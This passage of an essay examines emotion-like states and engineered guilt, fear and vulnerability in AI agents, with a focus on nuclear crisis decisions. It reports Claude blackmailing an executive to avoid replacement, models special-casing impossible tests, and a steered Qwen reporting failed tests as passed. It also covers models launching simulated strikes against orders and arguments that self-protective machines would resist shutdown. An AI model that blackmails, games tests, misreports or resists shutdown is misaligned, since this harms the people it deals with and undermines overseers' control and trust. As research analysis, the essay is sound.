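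The result looks like an appraisal, in which the model combines a number with learned information about the drug and represents the danger. It is also relevant to Tong Zhao's doubt about whether models grasp what is at stake, since Claude's internal activity varied with the stakes in at least this case. However, one person's overdose is a much more familiar subject in human writing than a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

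The vectors also affected the model's choices. Anthropic asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. Claude tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions, and steering with those vectors while it read an option made it prefer that option more.

### Blackmail with seven minutes left

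In one Anthropic experiment, Claude played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from company emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The "desperate" vector first became active as Claude read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. Its activation rose again as Claude considered its own position, noted that "only 7 minutes remain", and decided to blackmail the executive. It returned to normal when Claude went back to routine emails.

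Claude blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering. Anthropic's summary of the study gives only the direction of most steering effects, but Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior* reports rates for desperation and calm:

| Change to the model's activity | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Blackmail in 22% of runs |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
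| Less "desperate", or more "calm" | 0% |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |
| Moderately more "angry" | More blackmail |
| Much more "angry" | Claude reveals the affair to the whole company |

More anger therefore did not always lead to more blackmail. A blackmailer has leverage only while the information stays secret, and the very angry model gave up that leverage by revealing it. A researcher who counted only blackmail could mistake this for restraint. Similarly, a researcher who counted only threats in a wargame could mistake an angry agent's shift from threats to attacks for restraint.

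Claude did more harm when it was less nervous, which gives some support to Payne's suggestion that fear restrains. But desperation, which is also a negative emotion, increased harm. A designer who removed all negative emotions might therefore remove some of the hesitation along with the desperation.

Positive states can also be dangerous. Anthropic studied a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in tasks where it could take destructive actions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reports that vectors for pleasant emotions made these actions more common, while vectors for unpleasant ones made the model stop and think. A confident agent could therefore escalate a crisis without being desperate.

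The blackmail rates come from an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says the released model rarely behaves this way. The scenario was also contrived, since its designers supplied the threat, the deadline and the secret. The experiment shows that changing the vector can change a serious decision, but the 22% rate is not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail in normal use.

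### Cheating on impossible tests

The second experiment used programming tasks that no legitimate solution could pass. In one, Claude had to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. Claude then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that worked for those lists but not for lists in general.

Activation of the "desperate" vector started low, rose after each failure, jumped when Claude considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. Adding the vector increased cheating, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. The cheating rate ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the direction and strength of steering with the "desperate" vector.

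In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar state in three open models. They built a vector for "task badness" from 1,774 short stories in which ordinary jobs, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests and told it not to edit the tests. In runs where the model cheated, task badness rose over the ten turns beforehand and fell sharply afterwards. In runs where it failed honestly, task badness stayed high.

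In 73% of the honest runs, task badness reached the level at which cheating occurred in other runs, so no particular level led to cheating. The researchers describe task badness as a pressure that makes cheating more likely.

On one task, Qwen cheated 97% of the time without steering. These are the rates after the researchers subtracted various directions at the same strength:

| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
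|---|---|
| Random | About 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Subtracting twice as much task badness stopped the cheating altogether, but only because Qwen misreported failures as successes. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly said that the test had passed just after reading that it had failed. An AI military adviser steered in the same way might mistake a failed operation for a success. Anyone who steers an agent away from distress would have to check that it still recognizes bad news.

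### Why a calm tone proves little

Subtracting the "calm" representation from Claude increased cheating and made its output obviously agitated, with text in capitals and, at one point, a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding the "desperate" representation increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was composed and methodical, with no emotional wording.

A calm recommendation is therefore weak evidence of a calm decision process. Suppose that 20 of an adviser's 100 recommendations come from a desperate state. If it words 60% of those calmly, and 95% of the other 80, then 12 of its 88 calmly worded recommendations come from desperation. A president who reads one of the 88 should lower their estimate of the chance that desperation shaped it from 20% to only about 14%. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows how often a model's own desperation,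 as opposed to desperation that researchers added, goes unexpressed.

Asking the model how it feels may not help either. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) finds that language models do not report pain states that researchers inject into them. One of its tests compares Llama-3.1-8B's answers and its reports about its own condition with and without the injected state.

Anthropic concludes from this gap that penalising emotional language in training may teach a model to hide the state without losing it. The gap also means that the lack of horror Payne noticed in the models' reasoning is weak evidence that no fear vector was active.

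### Whose emotion is it?

A model can represent fear because it is reading a frightened character's words, without being in a fearful state itself. In Anthropic's results, for example, the "desperate" vector was active while Claude read the executive's emails. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) therefore describes the evidence as concerning emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. It notes that Claude has separate representations of the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, but that the present-speaker representations overlap with those from third-person stories.

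If an active emotion vector changes the decision a model writes, it makes little difference to escalation whether the fear "belongs" to the model or to the president it is playing. The distinction matters more for how long the emotion lasts. Anthropic found that the vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or coming text and do not continuously track Claude's mood. An AI leader's anger at an attack might therefore fade unless the record of earlier turns evoked it again, whereas a human leader could stay angry between meetings.

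Steering might also disturb a model in ways unrelated to emotion. This was a serious problem for Lin and colleagues, whose random vectors changed choices as much as their emotion vectors did. Such a disturbance explains Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' result less well, because their random vector had no effect on cheating. However, their nostalgia vector reduced cheating somewhat, which is hard to explain by the meaning of nostalgia.

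Peiris's more fundamental objection is that the model may represent the situation, such as being watched or running out of options, and that emotion vectors pick this up only because people describe such situations in emotional language. The "desperate" vector would then partly measure having no acceptable way forward. In one of her examples, Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. Activation of its "desperate" vector rose, then fell once the model settled on a trivial version of the problem. Vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as it presented an incorrect proof, which let it finish without solving anything.

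She also thinks that cheating in a composed tone is evidence against desperation as the cause, because a desperate agent should sound desperate. This argument is less convincing, because people can do desperate things in carefully written letters, and a functional emotion only has to influence behaviour.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues provide some evidence on whether emotion or situation matters more. They split their task-badness vector into a part that 53 emotion vectors could account for and a remainder. Subtracting the emotional part, which resembled a blend of desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated, reduced Qwen's cheating from 97% to 33%. Subtracting the remainder, which overlapped with task impossibility, reduced it only to 70%. The part resembling distress therefore had more influence in Qwen than the part related to the task. This doesn't settle the question, because Peiris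 could reply that the emotion vectors themselves contain information about situations.

The emotion words can also mislead. "Desperate" suggests suffering, but Anthropic says its results don't show that models feel anything. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that some of these vectors reflect conflicting demands on the model's output and need their own names. Anthropic had already argued in its study that refusing all such language has a drawback, because "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern and helps researchers predict what the model will do. Such words are useful as long as the predictions are right, but a researcher who assumed from the word "angry" that Claude would keep making harsher threats would have been wrong.

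### How well the results hold in other models

Researchers have found similar emotion vectors in several open models, but have reproduced the effects on behaviour less often. Hollowell repeated the analysis on Google's Gemma 2 27B, using new stories written by Claude. The main direction correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72. The correlation for arousal reached 0.67, but only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions, so he does not count it as replicated. The model had been trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant, which supports the idea that these representations come from human writing.

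van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found valence in two smaller models, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. Arousal depended on which model had written the stories. With one set of stories the correlations reached 0.45 and 0.41, and with the other they stayed at 0.21 or below. If arousal is hard to recover, a monitor built on such vectors may find it easier to tell good from bad than panic from gloom. Neither replication tested whether the vectors affect decisions.

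Such a monitor would also have to read whole passages. Hollowell found that over half of his vectors were most active on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the", even in emotional passages.

Steering studies on open models give weaker support. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports shifts in the expected direction in all nine models tested, but it measures emotional activity inside the models, not choices in a conflict. An informal project called *Gemotions* repeated the blackmail scenario on Gemma 4 31B, with 100 runs per condition. The model blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with more desperation, 82% with more calm and 91% with less calm. These differences are in the expected direction, but the three-point increase with more desperation could easily be chance. Even a gap as large as the nine points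 between more and less calm would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

Subtracting task badness reduced cheating in Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' other two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, but both differed from Qwen. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in runs that failed without cheating as in runs that cheated. In Gemma-4-31B, steering had no effect on a second task, in which the model could copy a competitor's work and may not have classed this as cheating. The steering that worked in Qwen was about ten times stronger than the natural rise in task badness before Qwen cheated, so that rise probably explains only part of the cheating.

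### Could desperation explain nuclear use under a deadline?

Claude's "desperate" vector was active when Claude was minutes from being replaced, when it kept failing a test, and when it was running out of tokens in a long programming session. A leader who faces certain defeat on a fixed final turn is in a similar position. Payne's deadlines may have activated something like desperation in GPT-5.2, making it more willing to use nuclear weapons.

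The simpler explanation is still that GPT-5.2 predicts when the other side can no longer retaliate. It struck on the last move of Touchent's game even when it was far ahead, and it turned against generous partners in the last round of de Melo and colleagues' game. Neither situation was desperate, though desperation might also have contributed to GPT-5.2's behavior in the games it was losing.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks like a better candidate, since in English it launched far more often in Touchent's game when it was losing badly than when it was far ahead. But a calculating player would also launch more often when losing, because a player far ahead doesn't need to, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether emotion or calculation explains the difference.

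Researchers could test whether desperation contributes to a model's decision to launch a nuclear strike by recording the desperation vector on each turn, and by subtracting it in some games. If desperation matters, the vector's activation should rise as defeat approaches, even in games with no fixed end, and subtracting it should reduce nuclear use more than subtracting a random vector does. If the model is only calculating, it should strike on the last turn regardless of the vector's activation. Researchers would have to measure the activation while the model decides, because a briefing about a desperate country could raise it by itself. A low reading after the decision would be weak evidence against desperation, since desperation fell in Claude once it had found a way to cheat, and might also fall in a model playing a leader once it had settled on a nuclear strike.

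Nobody appears to have published measurements of emotion vectors during a crisis game. Peiris proposed in April 2026 taking such measurements in simulations like Payne's. The nearest experiments are Lin and colleagues' dollar auction, where they added emotions to small models, and Abdurahman and colleagues' virtual town, where they steered models using threat and hostility. Outside researchers can't read the internal activity of GPT-5.2 or Claude, so they would have to run the games on open models or rely on the developers to take the measurements.

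## Guilt, fear and vulnerability built into machines as restraints

Claude's "desperate" vector formed during training without anyone designing it. Other researchers have deliberately added something like an emotion to a machine to make it more careful. They have proposed guilt for armed robots, fear for programs that learn by trial and error, and a vulnerable body for robots that work among people. Most of these designs include a specific rule, so we can work out what the rule would do in a nuclear crisis, even though the researchers didn't have one in mind.

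### Guilt that disables weapons

Ronald Arkin argued that robots without anger or panic could behave better than soldiers, but he also helped design a robot with guilt. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016), guilt is a number in the robot's control program. They stress that they don't use the word to mean the robot experiences anything.

The robot also has a constraint called an ethical governor, which checks each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement before the robot fires. In one simulated mission, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it is allowed to attack. Its control program orders an attack, but the governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as a protected cultural landmark.

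The governor judges each attack separately, so it would be just as permissive after ten mistakes as before the first. A second component, the ethical adaptor, gives the robot a memory of its mistakes. After each attack, the robot estimates the damage from its sensors and from reports by troops on the ground. If the damage exceeds its prediction by more than a set margin, guilt rises:

added guilt = scaling factor × (harm score − guilt threshold)

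The scaling factor is 1 for missions of low military importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The harm score adds up four kinds of harm, each multiplied by a weight:

| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

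Criticism from human operators also raises guilt, and guilt never falls during a mission. The robot can no longer use a class of weapon once guilt passes the limit for that class, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. If guilt reaches its maximum, the robot can't fire at all until someone has reviewed the mission, although it can still do jobs such as reconnaissance.

In the published test, a simulated unmanned helicopter carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun on a mission of medium importance. The maximum guilt is 100. It bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm, but the bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. Arkin and colleagues score each of the two underestimates as 1 and subtract no threshold:

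0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This disables the bombs. The helicopter then attacks its next target with a missile, causing more unexpected civilian casualties. Guilt reaches 100, and the helicopter loses all its weapons, including the chain gun, which it never fired. The researchers chose the numbers arbitrarily, so the test shows that the program works as intended, but not that it would make a real aircraft safer.

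### What the guilt rule misses

Under this rule, guilt depends more on whether the robot underestimated the harm than on how much harm it caused. If the governor allows an attack that kills 100 civilians, as the robot predicted, guilt doesn't rise unless someone criticises the attack. It also doesn't rise if the robot overestimates the damage beforehand, or fails to detect bodies under the rubble afterwards.

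The scaling factor reduces guilt most on the most important missions. The bombing in the test would add 77 points of guilt on a mission of low importance but only 38.5 on one of high importance, so it would take three such attacks, rather than two, to disarm the helicopter. A government fighting for its survival would presumably rate most of its missions as highly important.

An opponent who knows the rule could also exploit it by hiding civilians near military targets or inventing casualties. Two such incidents might be enough to disarm an aircraft. Operators can override the shutdown if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an outside review. The override protects them from this tactic, but it also lets an angry or desperate commander remove the restraint.

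The adaptor's main problem in a nuclear crisis is that it adds guilt only after an attack, so it can't prevent the first nuclear strike. People can hold back because they expect to feel guilty, but the adaptor has no equivalent. It would be more useful lower on the escalation ladder, where a robot could lose the use of its most destructive weapons after a series of misjudged strikes, before a border clash became a war.

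A developer could get the same behavior from a simple counter that withdraws weapons as misjudged strikes accumulate. Arkin has since turned to moral emotions in human-robot interaction. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a project on how robots can decide what to do when ethical theories conflict.

### A learned fear of danger

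Unlike this version of guilt, fear can affect a decision before any harm occurs. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) added a form of fear to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring more reward.

The agents Lipton and colleagues studied learn by training a neural network on their past experiences. As an agent gets better at avoiding disasters, disasters make up less and less of its training data. The network eventually forgets them, and the agent drifts back towards them. A large negative reward for disasters doesn't solve the problem, because the network forgets that too. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians from time to time to remember to avoid them.

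Their solution is a second network, the fear model. Whenever a disaster happens, the program stores the last few situations before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It never discards the dangerous ones. From these examples, the fear model learns to estimate the probability, *d*, that a situation will soon lead to disaster. The program multiplies *d* by a weight, *w*, and subtracts the result from the reward the agent expects:

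value of an action = expected reward − *w* × *d*

Suppose an agent playing a national leader expects escalation to be worth 10, with a danger of 0.3, and holding back to be worth 6, with a danger of 0.02. Its choice depends on the weight:

| Weight | Value of escalating | Value of holding back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Escalate |
| 10 | 7 | 5.8 | Escalate |
| 20 | 4 | 5.6 | Hold back |

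The two options are equally good when 10 − 0.3*w* = 6 − 0.02*w*, which gives a weight of 4 ÷ 0.28, or about 14.3. The agent holds back at any higher weight. If the fear model estimates the danger of escalating at 0.15, half its true level, the agent escalates unless the weight is above about 30.8.

### How the frightened agents did

Lipton and colleagues first tested fear in a simple game in which the player earns more by standing higher on a hill but dies by going over the edge. An ordinary agent soon learned to stop in time, but with further training it began to walk uphill wherever it was, and fell off. All the agents with fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

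In a second game, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Fear worked poorly when the program labelled only the last few moves before a fall as dangerous, because by then the agent could not recover. It worked better when the program labelled the last 20 moves, which often gave the agent a mild warning while it could still prevent the fall.

The researchers also tested fear in three Atari games, counting each lost life as a disaster. In Asteroids, the agents with fear scored higher and died less often. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, they scored higher but died about as often as ordinary agents. Lipton and colleagues suggest that trading lives for points may have been worthwhile for these agents. An agent in a crisis could make the same trade. If escalation were worth 100 instead of 10 in the example above, the weight would have to exceed about 336 before the agent held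 back.

These experiments are about a decade old and used much simpler agents than today's language models, but researchers are still developing the idea. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) draws on research into how people acquire and lose fears. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) gives an agent a "flashbulb memory" of unsafe situations and adds a penalty when a new situation resembles them.

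*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses the kind of trade seen in Seaquest by making the penalty for a crash so large that no route ending in a crash can score better than a safe one. For example, if a car can earn at most 1 point per step over 100 steps, and later rewards and penalties count as much as early ones, a penalty of more than 100 is enough.

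### No nuclear wars to learn from

A fear model learns from disasters. The agents in these games could die many times, whereas no crisis between nuclear powers has ended in a nuclear exchange. If a developer trained the model on simulated wars, it would learn the danger the simulation's designer assumed. Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis are real, but nobody knows how close each one came to war, so nobody knows what *d* should be.

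Another option is to learn from what people avoid. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) uses a method that infers people's goals from their behavior. The method considers how careful people are, so it can distinguish catastrophic outcomes from merely undesirable ones, and the agent can learn about a catastrophe without causing it. Kennedy's decision not to bomb the missile site in Cuba would then show how bad he thought the result might be. But a leader may also be careful for political reasons, and the method still needs work before it can handle real human behavior.

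A language model might have learned a sense of danger from text, as Claude seems to have done for drug overdoses. But nobody could check whether its estimates for nuclear crises were accurate, because there are no nuclear wars to compare them with.

Lipton and colleagues also assume that the best strategy rarely comes close to disaster. They point out that a parked car can't be underwater a second later, so an agent can learn to stay away from the water. But two nuclear powers with missiles ready to launch are always a few steps from disaster, so a fear model might label every situation as dangerous and give the agent no reason to prefer one option to another.

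This assumption also limits how much reward an agent loses by being fearful. Lipton and colleagues prove that the average reward falls by at most the weight given to fear times the share of time that the best strategy spends in danger. With a maximum reward of 1 per step, a weight of 0.5 and a share of 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. If the best bargaining strategy deliberately risked war 40% of the time, the loss could be as much as 0.2 per step.

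### When fear favours a first strike

A developer also has to decide what counts as a disaster. Suppose it is the destruction of the agent's own nuclear forces. Waiting is worth 6 but carries a 50% chance that the rival will destroy those forces. Striking first is worth only 2 but reduces that chance to 30%. If the agent's fear gives the disaster a weight of *w*, waiting is worth 6 − 0.5*w* and striking first is worth 2 − 0.3*w*. The agent waits if *w* is below 20 and strikes if it is above, so making it more afraid makes it more likely to start a nuclear war. Its software then builds into one side what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

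The result changes if any nuclear use, by either side, counts as a disaster. Striking first then makes disaster certain and is worth 2 − *w*, which is less than the value of waiting at every weight. But retaliation is also nuclear use, so an agent that fears all nuclear use equally may not retaliate, and a rival who knows this is less deterred from attacking.

### A machine with a body to protect

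In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a machine that would have something of its own to lose, whereas Arkin's robot and Lipton's agents can lose only points. Man and Damasio start from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep conditions such as body temperature within the limits of survival. A robot made of soft materials and sensors could detect a cut in its skin and work to repair it. They think protecting itself in this way could give a machine an equivalent of feelings and a reason to care about what it does.

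The researchers recognise that a robot that protects itself could threaten people. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports that they propose two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and think a robot with feelings would behave ethically if its feelings depended on those of others.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested a simplified version of this. Each agent in their simulations has a drive, a number that grows as the agent's body moves away from a healthy state, and the agent earns a reward when that number falls. In the simplest simulation, two agents each have high or low energy, and only one can reach the food. At each step, that agent either eats or passes food to its partner. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

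The agent with the food did not learn to share it when it only had to look after itself. Being able to see that its partner was hungry made no difference. It learned to share when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

An agent's drive is about 3.0 when its energy is low and close to zero when its energy is high. When both agents are hungry, eating reduces the total drive by about 2.9 and passing the food reduces it by about 1.5, so the agent eats first. When only the partner is hungry, only passing the food reduces the total.

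The experiment shows that giving weight to others' welfare matters, but not that vulnerability is necessary. The result seems to count against the view that a decision-maker needs to know what others feel but doesn't need to feel it too. However, the agent that could see its partner's hunger had no reason to act on it, because its reward didn't depend on the partner. A programmer could also put the partner's welfare directly into the objective of an agent with no body.

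In another simulation, agents had to work out their partner's state from its outward expressions. They first learned how their own expressions corresponded to their own energy, then applied this to the partner. Agents that perceived and shared the partner's state kept themselves and their partner alive for an average of about 2,800 steps, compared with about 340 for agents that only perceived it. But both agents used the same expressions for the same states and had no reason to deceive each other. A rival government may express distress differently, or fake it to win concessions.

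The weight an agent gives to others' drives would also matter in a crisis. Suppose a strike would spare the agent's own country 10 units of distress but cause 30 in the rival country. If the agent gives the rival's distress a weight of 0.5, those 30 units count as 15, so the strike makes the total worse by 5 and the agent holds back. If the weight is below a third, the agent strikes. If the agent shares only its own citizens' distress, empathy makes it more willing to strike.

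### Would a machine with something to lose be safer?

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that machines that recognise or imitate emotions without sharing them are likely to behave like sociopaths, and that AI should be vulnerable and empathic. The case for vulnerability is that a machine that can be harmed has a reason to take harm seriously. The models in Payne's games lost nothing of their own when they used nuclear weapons. A vulnerable machine would have a goal that a nuclear war could threaten. Tong Zhao's doubt about stakes suggests that this condition is missing.

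Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* for "mortal" agents, which can enter states they can't recover from. Such an agent should try to keep many future options open and avoid irreversible changes. Their example is a glass jar, which is easy to close once opened but very hard to restore once smashed. An agent that weighed its actions this way would treat sanctions very differently from a nuclear strike. They also expect it to protect other agents, because cooperation usually gives everyone more options.

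But a machine may not lose the same things as the country it serves. A system in a deep bunker could survive a war that killed most of the population, and learning to protect its own hardware wouldn't teach it the value of their lives. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues also acknowledge that agents that see a situation as zero-sum may restrict each other's options. They argue that this often backfires in the long run, but leaders in a crisis may see the situation as zero-sum and have only hours to decide. Their argument is theoretical, and they leave testing it to future experiments.

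Self-protection also gives a machine a motive to strike first, which Arkin's expendable robot would lack. Such a machine might resist being switched off, since being off is one of the states it is built to avoid. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that, for many different goals, an AI system would tend to protect itself because it can't achieve its goal once it is shut down. Man and Damasio would make self-preservation a goal in its own right. Resistance to shutdown could be especially harmful in a crisis, where the best way to de-escalate may be to stand down the automated forces.

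Crable points out in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to avoid detection. She describes a less physical version of Damasio's idea, in which harmful actions disturb internal variables that represent the machine's health, and good actions stabilise them. A developer could define these variables so that an authorised shutdown counts as healthy. But the developer would then be deciding which actions to penalise, as with any other objective, and the machine would have nothing of its own at stake.

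If vulnerability did produce real feelings, the machine might suffer. *Artificial consciousness* reports that this concern led to a call for a moratorium until 2050 on research into conscious machines. Arkin's guilt variable and Lipton's fear model don't raise this problem in the same way, because neither needs to be felt to work.

### What calling it an emotion adds

Like "shame" in PMFserv, fear in this formula would lead to the same choices under another name, such as a penalty for risk. What matters more is how a penalty differs from a fixed rule. Here is how a penalty with a weight of 25 compares with two plain constraints in the examples above, assuming that escalation in the first two rows stops short of a nuclear strike:

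| Situation | Penalty with a weight of 25 | No option with a danger above 10% | No first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating is worth 10 | Holds back | Holds back | Escalates |
| Escalating is worth 100 | Escalates | Holds back | Escalates |
| Waiting may let the rival destroy its forces | Strikes first | No permitted option | Waits |

With the penalty, an agent can always rank its options, but a large enough prize outweighs the penalty. No prize can outweigh the limit on danger, but the agent can't use the limit to choose when every option is too dangerous. Only the ban on striking first prevents a nuclear war in the last row, and it doesn't depend on an accurate estimate of danger. It is also the closest of the three to the nuclear taboo.

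Thinking in terms of emotion can still lead to better designs. In Lipton and colleagues' experiments, replaying past disasters to the agent more often did not help, but adding fear, which keeps a separate record of danger and gives early warnings, did. The idea of guilt led to a design for a robot that loses weapons as its mistakes accumulate, a restraint the ethical governor alone doesn't provide. But an officer who hears that a drone has guilt may trust it more than one described as having a strike counter, even if the two behave identically.

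Emotional names can also hide what a design leaves out. People who feel guilty often try to repair the harm. Arkin and colleagues discuss a psychological model in which guilt works this way, but their adaptor only takes weapons away. In Payne's games, no model reported to its rival that a strike had been an accident. A machine that disclosed an unintended strike and offered compensation might do more to prevent escalation than one that lost access to its weapons without notifying anyone. A rule to report every accident to the other side could also achieve this, if the other side believed the report.

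## Designing and testing AI agents for crisis decisions

A defence ministry that wants a cautious AI adviser will probably buy a commercial language model rather than build one with a guilt variable. It would then control the model's instructions, a few settings and how officials use its answers. Researchers have tested some of these controls, mostly on small models and in simple games.

### Changing the instructions and settings

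Elbaum and Panter tested changes that an official with no technical training could make. They ran their wargame with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, and started each game with no crisis under way. They expected this model to be harder to restrain than the larger ones a government would use.

One change was to the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Suppose a model gives negotiation a probability of 80%, a blockade 19% and a nuclear strike 1%. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. They become 94.6%, 5.3% and 0.015%, which makes the strike nearly 70 times less likely.

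The other changes added fewer than 50 words each to a prompt of about 1,800 words. One summarised research on escalation. The other two told the model to write down private thoughts before acting, either about balancing its objectives against the risk of an unwanted response, or about ways to de-escalate. Each version ran ten times:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
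| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Thoughts about balancing risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Thoughts about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model information about escalation had little effect on its escalation score, but making it write about de-escalation more than halved the score and reduced nuclear actions across the ten games from about six to none. Escalation still increased over the 14 days in every version that Elbaum and Panter tracked, but the average score on the last day was 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt and 11.1 without it.

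This is the most direct evidence that a simple change can reduce escalation, but it comes from one small model and one peaceful starting point. The study also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a model that always gives way would score very well, even though it would lose the island as the defender in the island game.

Lowering the temperature helps only if the model's most likely choice is peaceful. If a model has a 60% chance of choosing a strike and a 40% chance of choosing negotiation, halving the temperature raises the chance of a strike to 69%. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in every one of Payne's deadline games, so a lower temperature would probably not have restrained it. A low temperature also doesn't remove the effects of emotion. In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues set their models to always pick the most likely word, and steering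 still changed many choices.

Instructions can fail too. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 newer models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Harmless-looking wording can also have large effects. Touchent's instruction to reason in English, for example, more than doubled Claude Sonnet's launches. A ministry should therefore test the exact prompt it plans to use and retest it after every edit.

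### Steering towards calm and auditing the reasoning

A developer with access to a model's internal activity could also change that activity to steer the model towards calm. This stopped Claude from committing blackmail in Anthropic's experiment, but nobody has published a test of it in a crisis game. Steering another model, Qwen, away from distress made it report failed tests as successes. Before using a model steered towards calm as an adviser, a developer could give it reports of failed operations and count how many it still described as failures.

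Lin and colleagues tried checking a model's reasoning without changing the model. They trained a simple program to estimate, from the words the model used, whether emotion had affected its decision. Given one affected and one unaffected decision, the program would pick out the affected one about 81% of the time. They had the model review the decisions that the program flagged.

The audit reduced drift, the average change in the models' choices, by only 4% to 9% in the five models tested. In Phi-4-mini, for example, drift fell from 0.196 to 0.179. The program was fairly good at spotting affected decisions, so the weak step may have been asking the same model to reconsider them.

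Sending flagged decisions to a person instead would create a lot of work. Suppose emotion has affected 50 of an adviser's 1,000 recommendations, and the program flags 70% of those and 25% of the rest. A reviewer would receive 35 affected recommendations and about 238 false alarms, so only about 13% of the warnings would be correct. The program would also miss desperation of the kind Claude expressed in composed, methodical prose.

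### Should an adviser sound afraid?

Emotional displays can change how people treat a machine even when nothing else about it changes. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) found that people in Japan and the United States cooperated less with machines than with other people. The difference disappeared when the machine expressed cooperative emotions, such as joy after both sides had cooperated.

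An AI adviser that sounded afraid might gain more influence than its evidence justifies. That influence could encourage either restraint or attack, because a leader who thinks waiting is dangerous might take the fear as a reason to strike first. Designers therefore can't rely on a frightened tone to restrain a leader.

People may defer to a machine whatever its tone. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran a simulation in which volunteers briefly saw images of targets, identified them as enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Making the robot more humanlike increased their trust only modestly. Officers with long experience of a system might be more sceptical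 than these volunteers.

The safest design is probably to replace expressions of emotion with the facts that would justify them. An AI adviser could report that the missiles would arrive in 25 minutes, that the decision can wait ten minutes, and that nine of the last 12 warnings of this type were false, rather than write that the president must act now. It should state its confidence as a probability that others can check. If it gives 100 forecasts a probability of 70%, about 70 of them should come true. This check would be more useful for border incidents than for nuclear attacks, because there are no past cases of nuclear attacks to count.

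The best argument for letting an AI adviser make some appeal to emotion is psychic numbing, people's tendency to feel less for victims as their number grows. A photograph of one child might affect a president more than an estimate of millions of deaths. But someone would have to choose the photograph, and an adviser that showed only the leader's own citizens could make a strike more likely.

### Making decisions in advance

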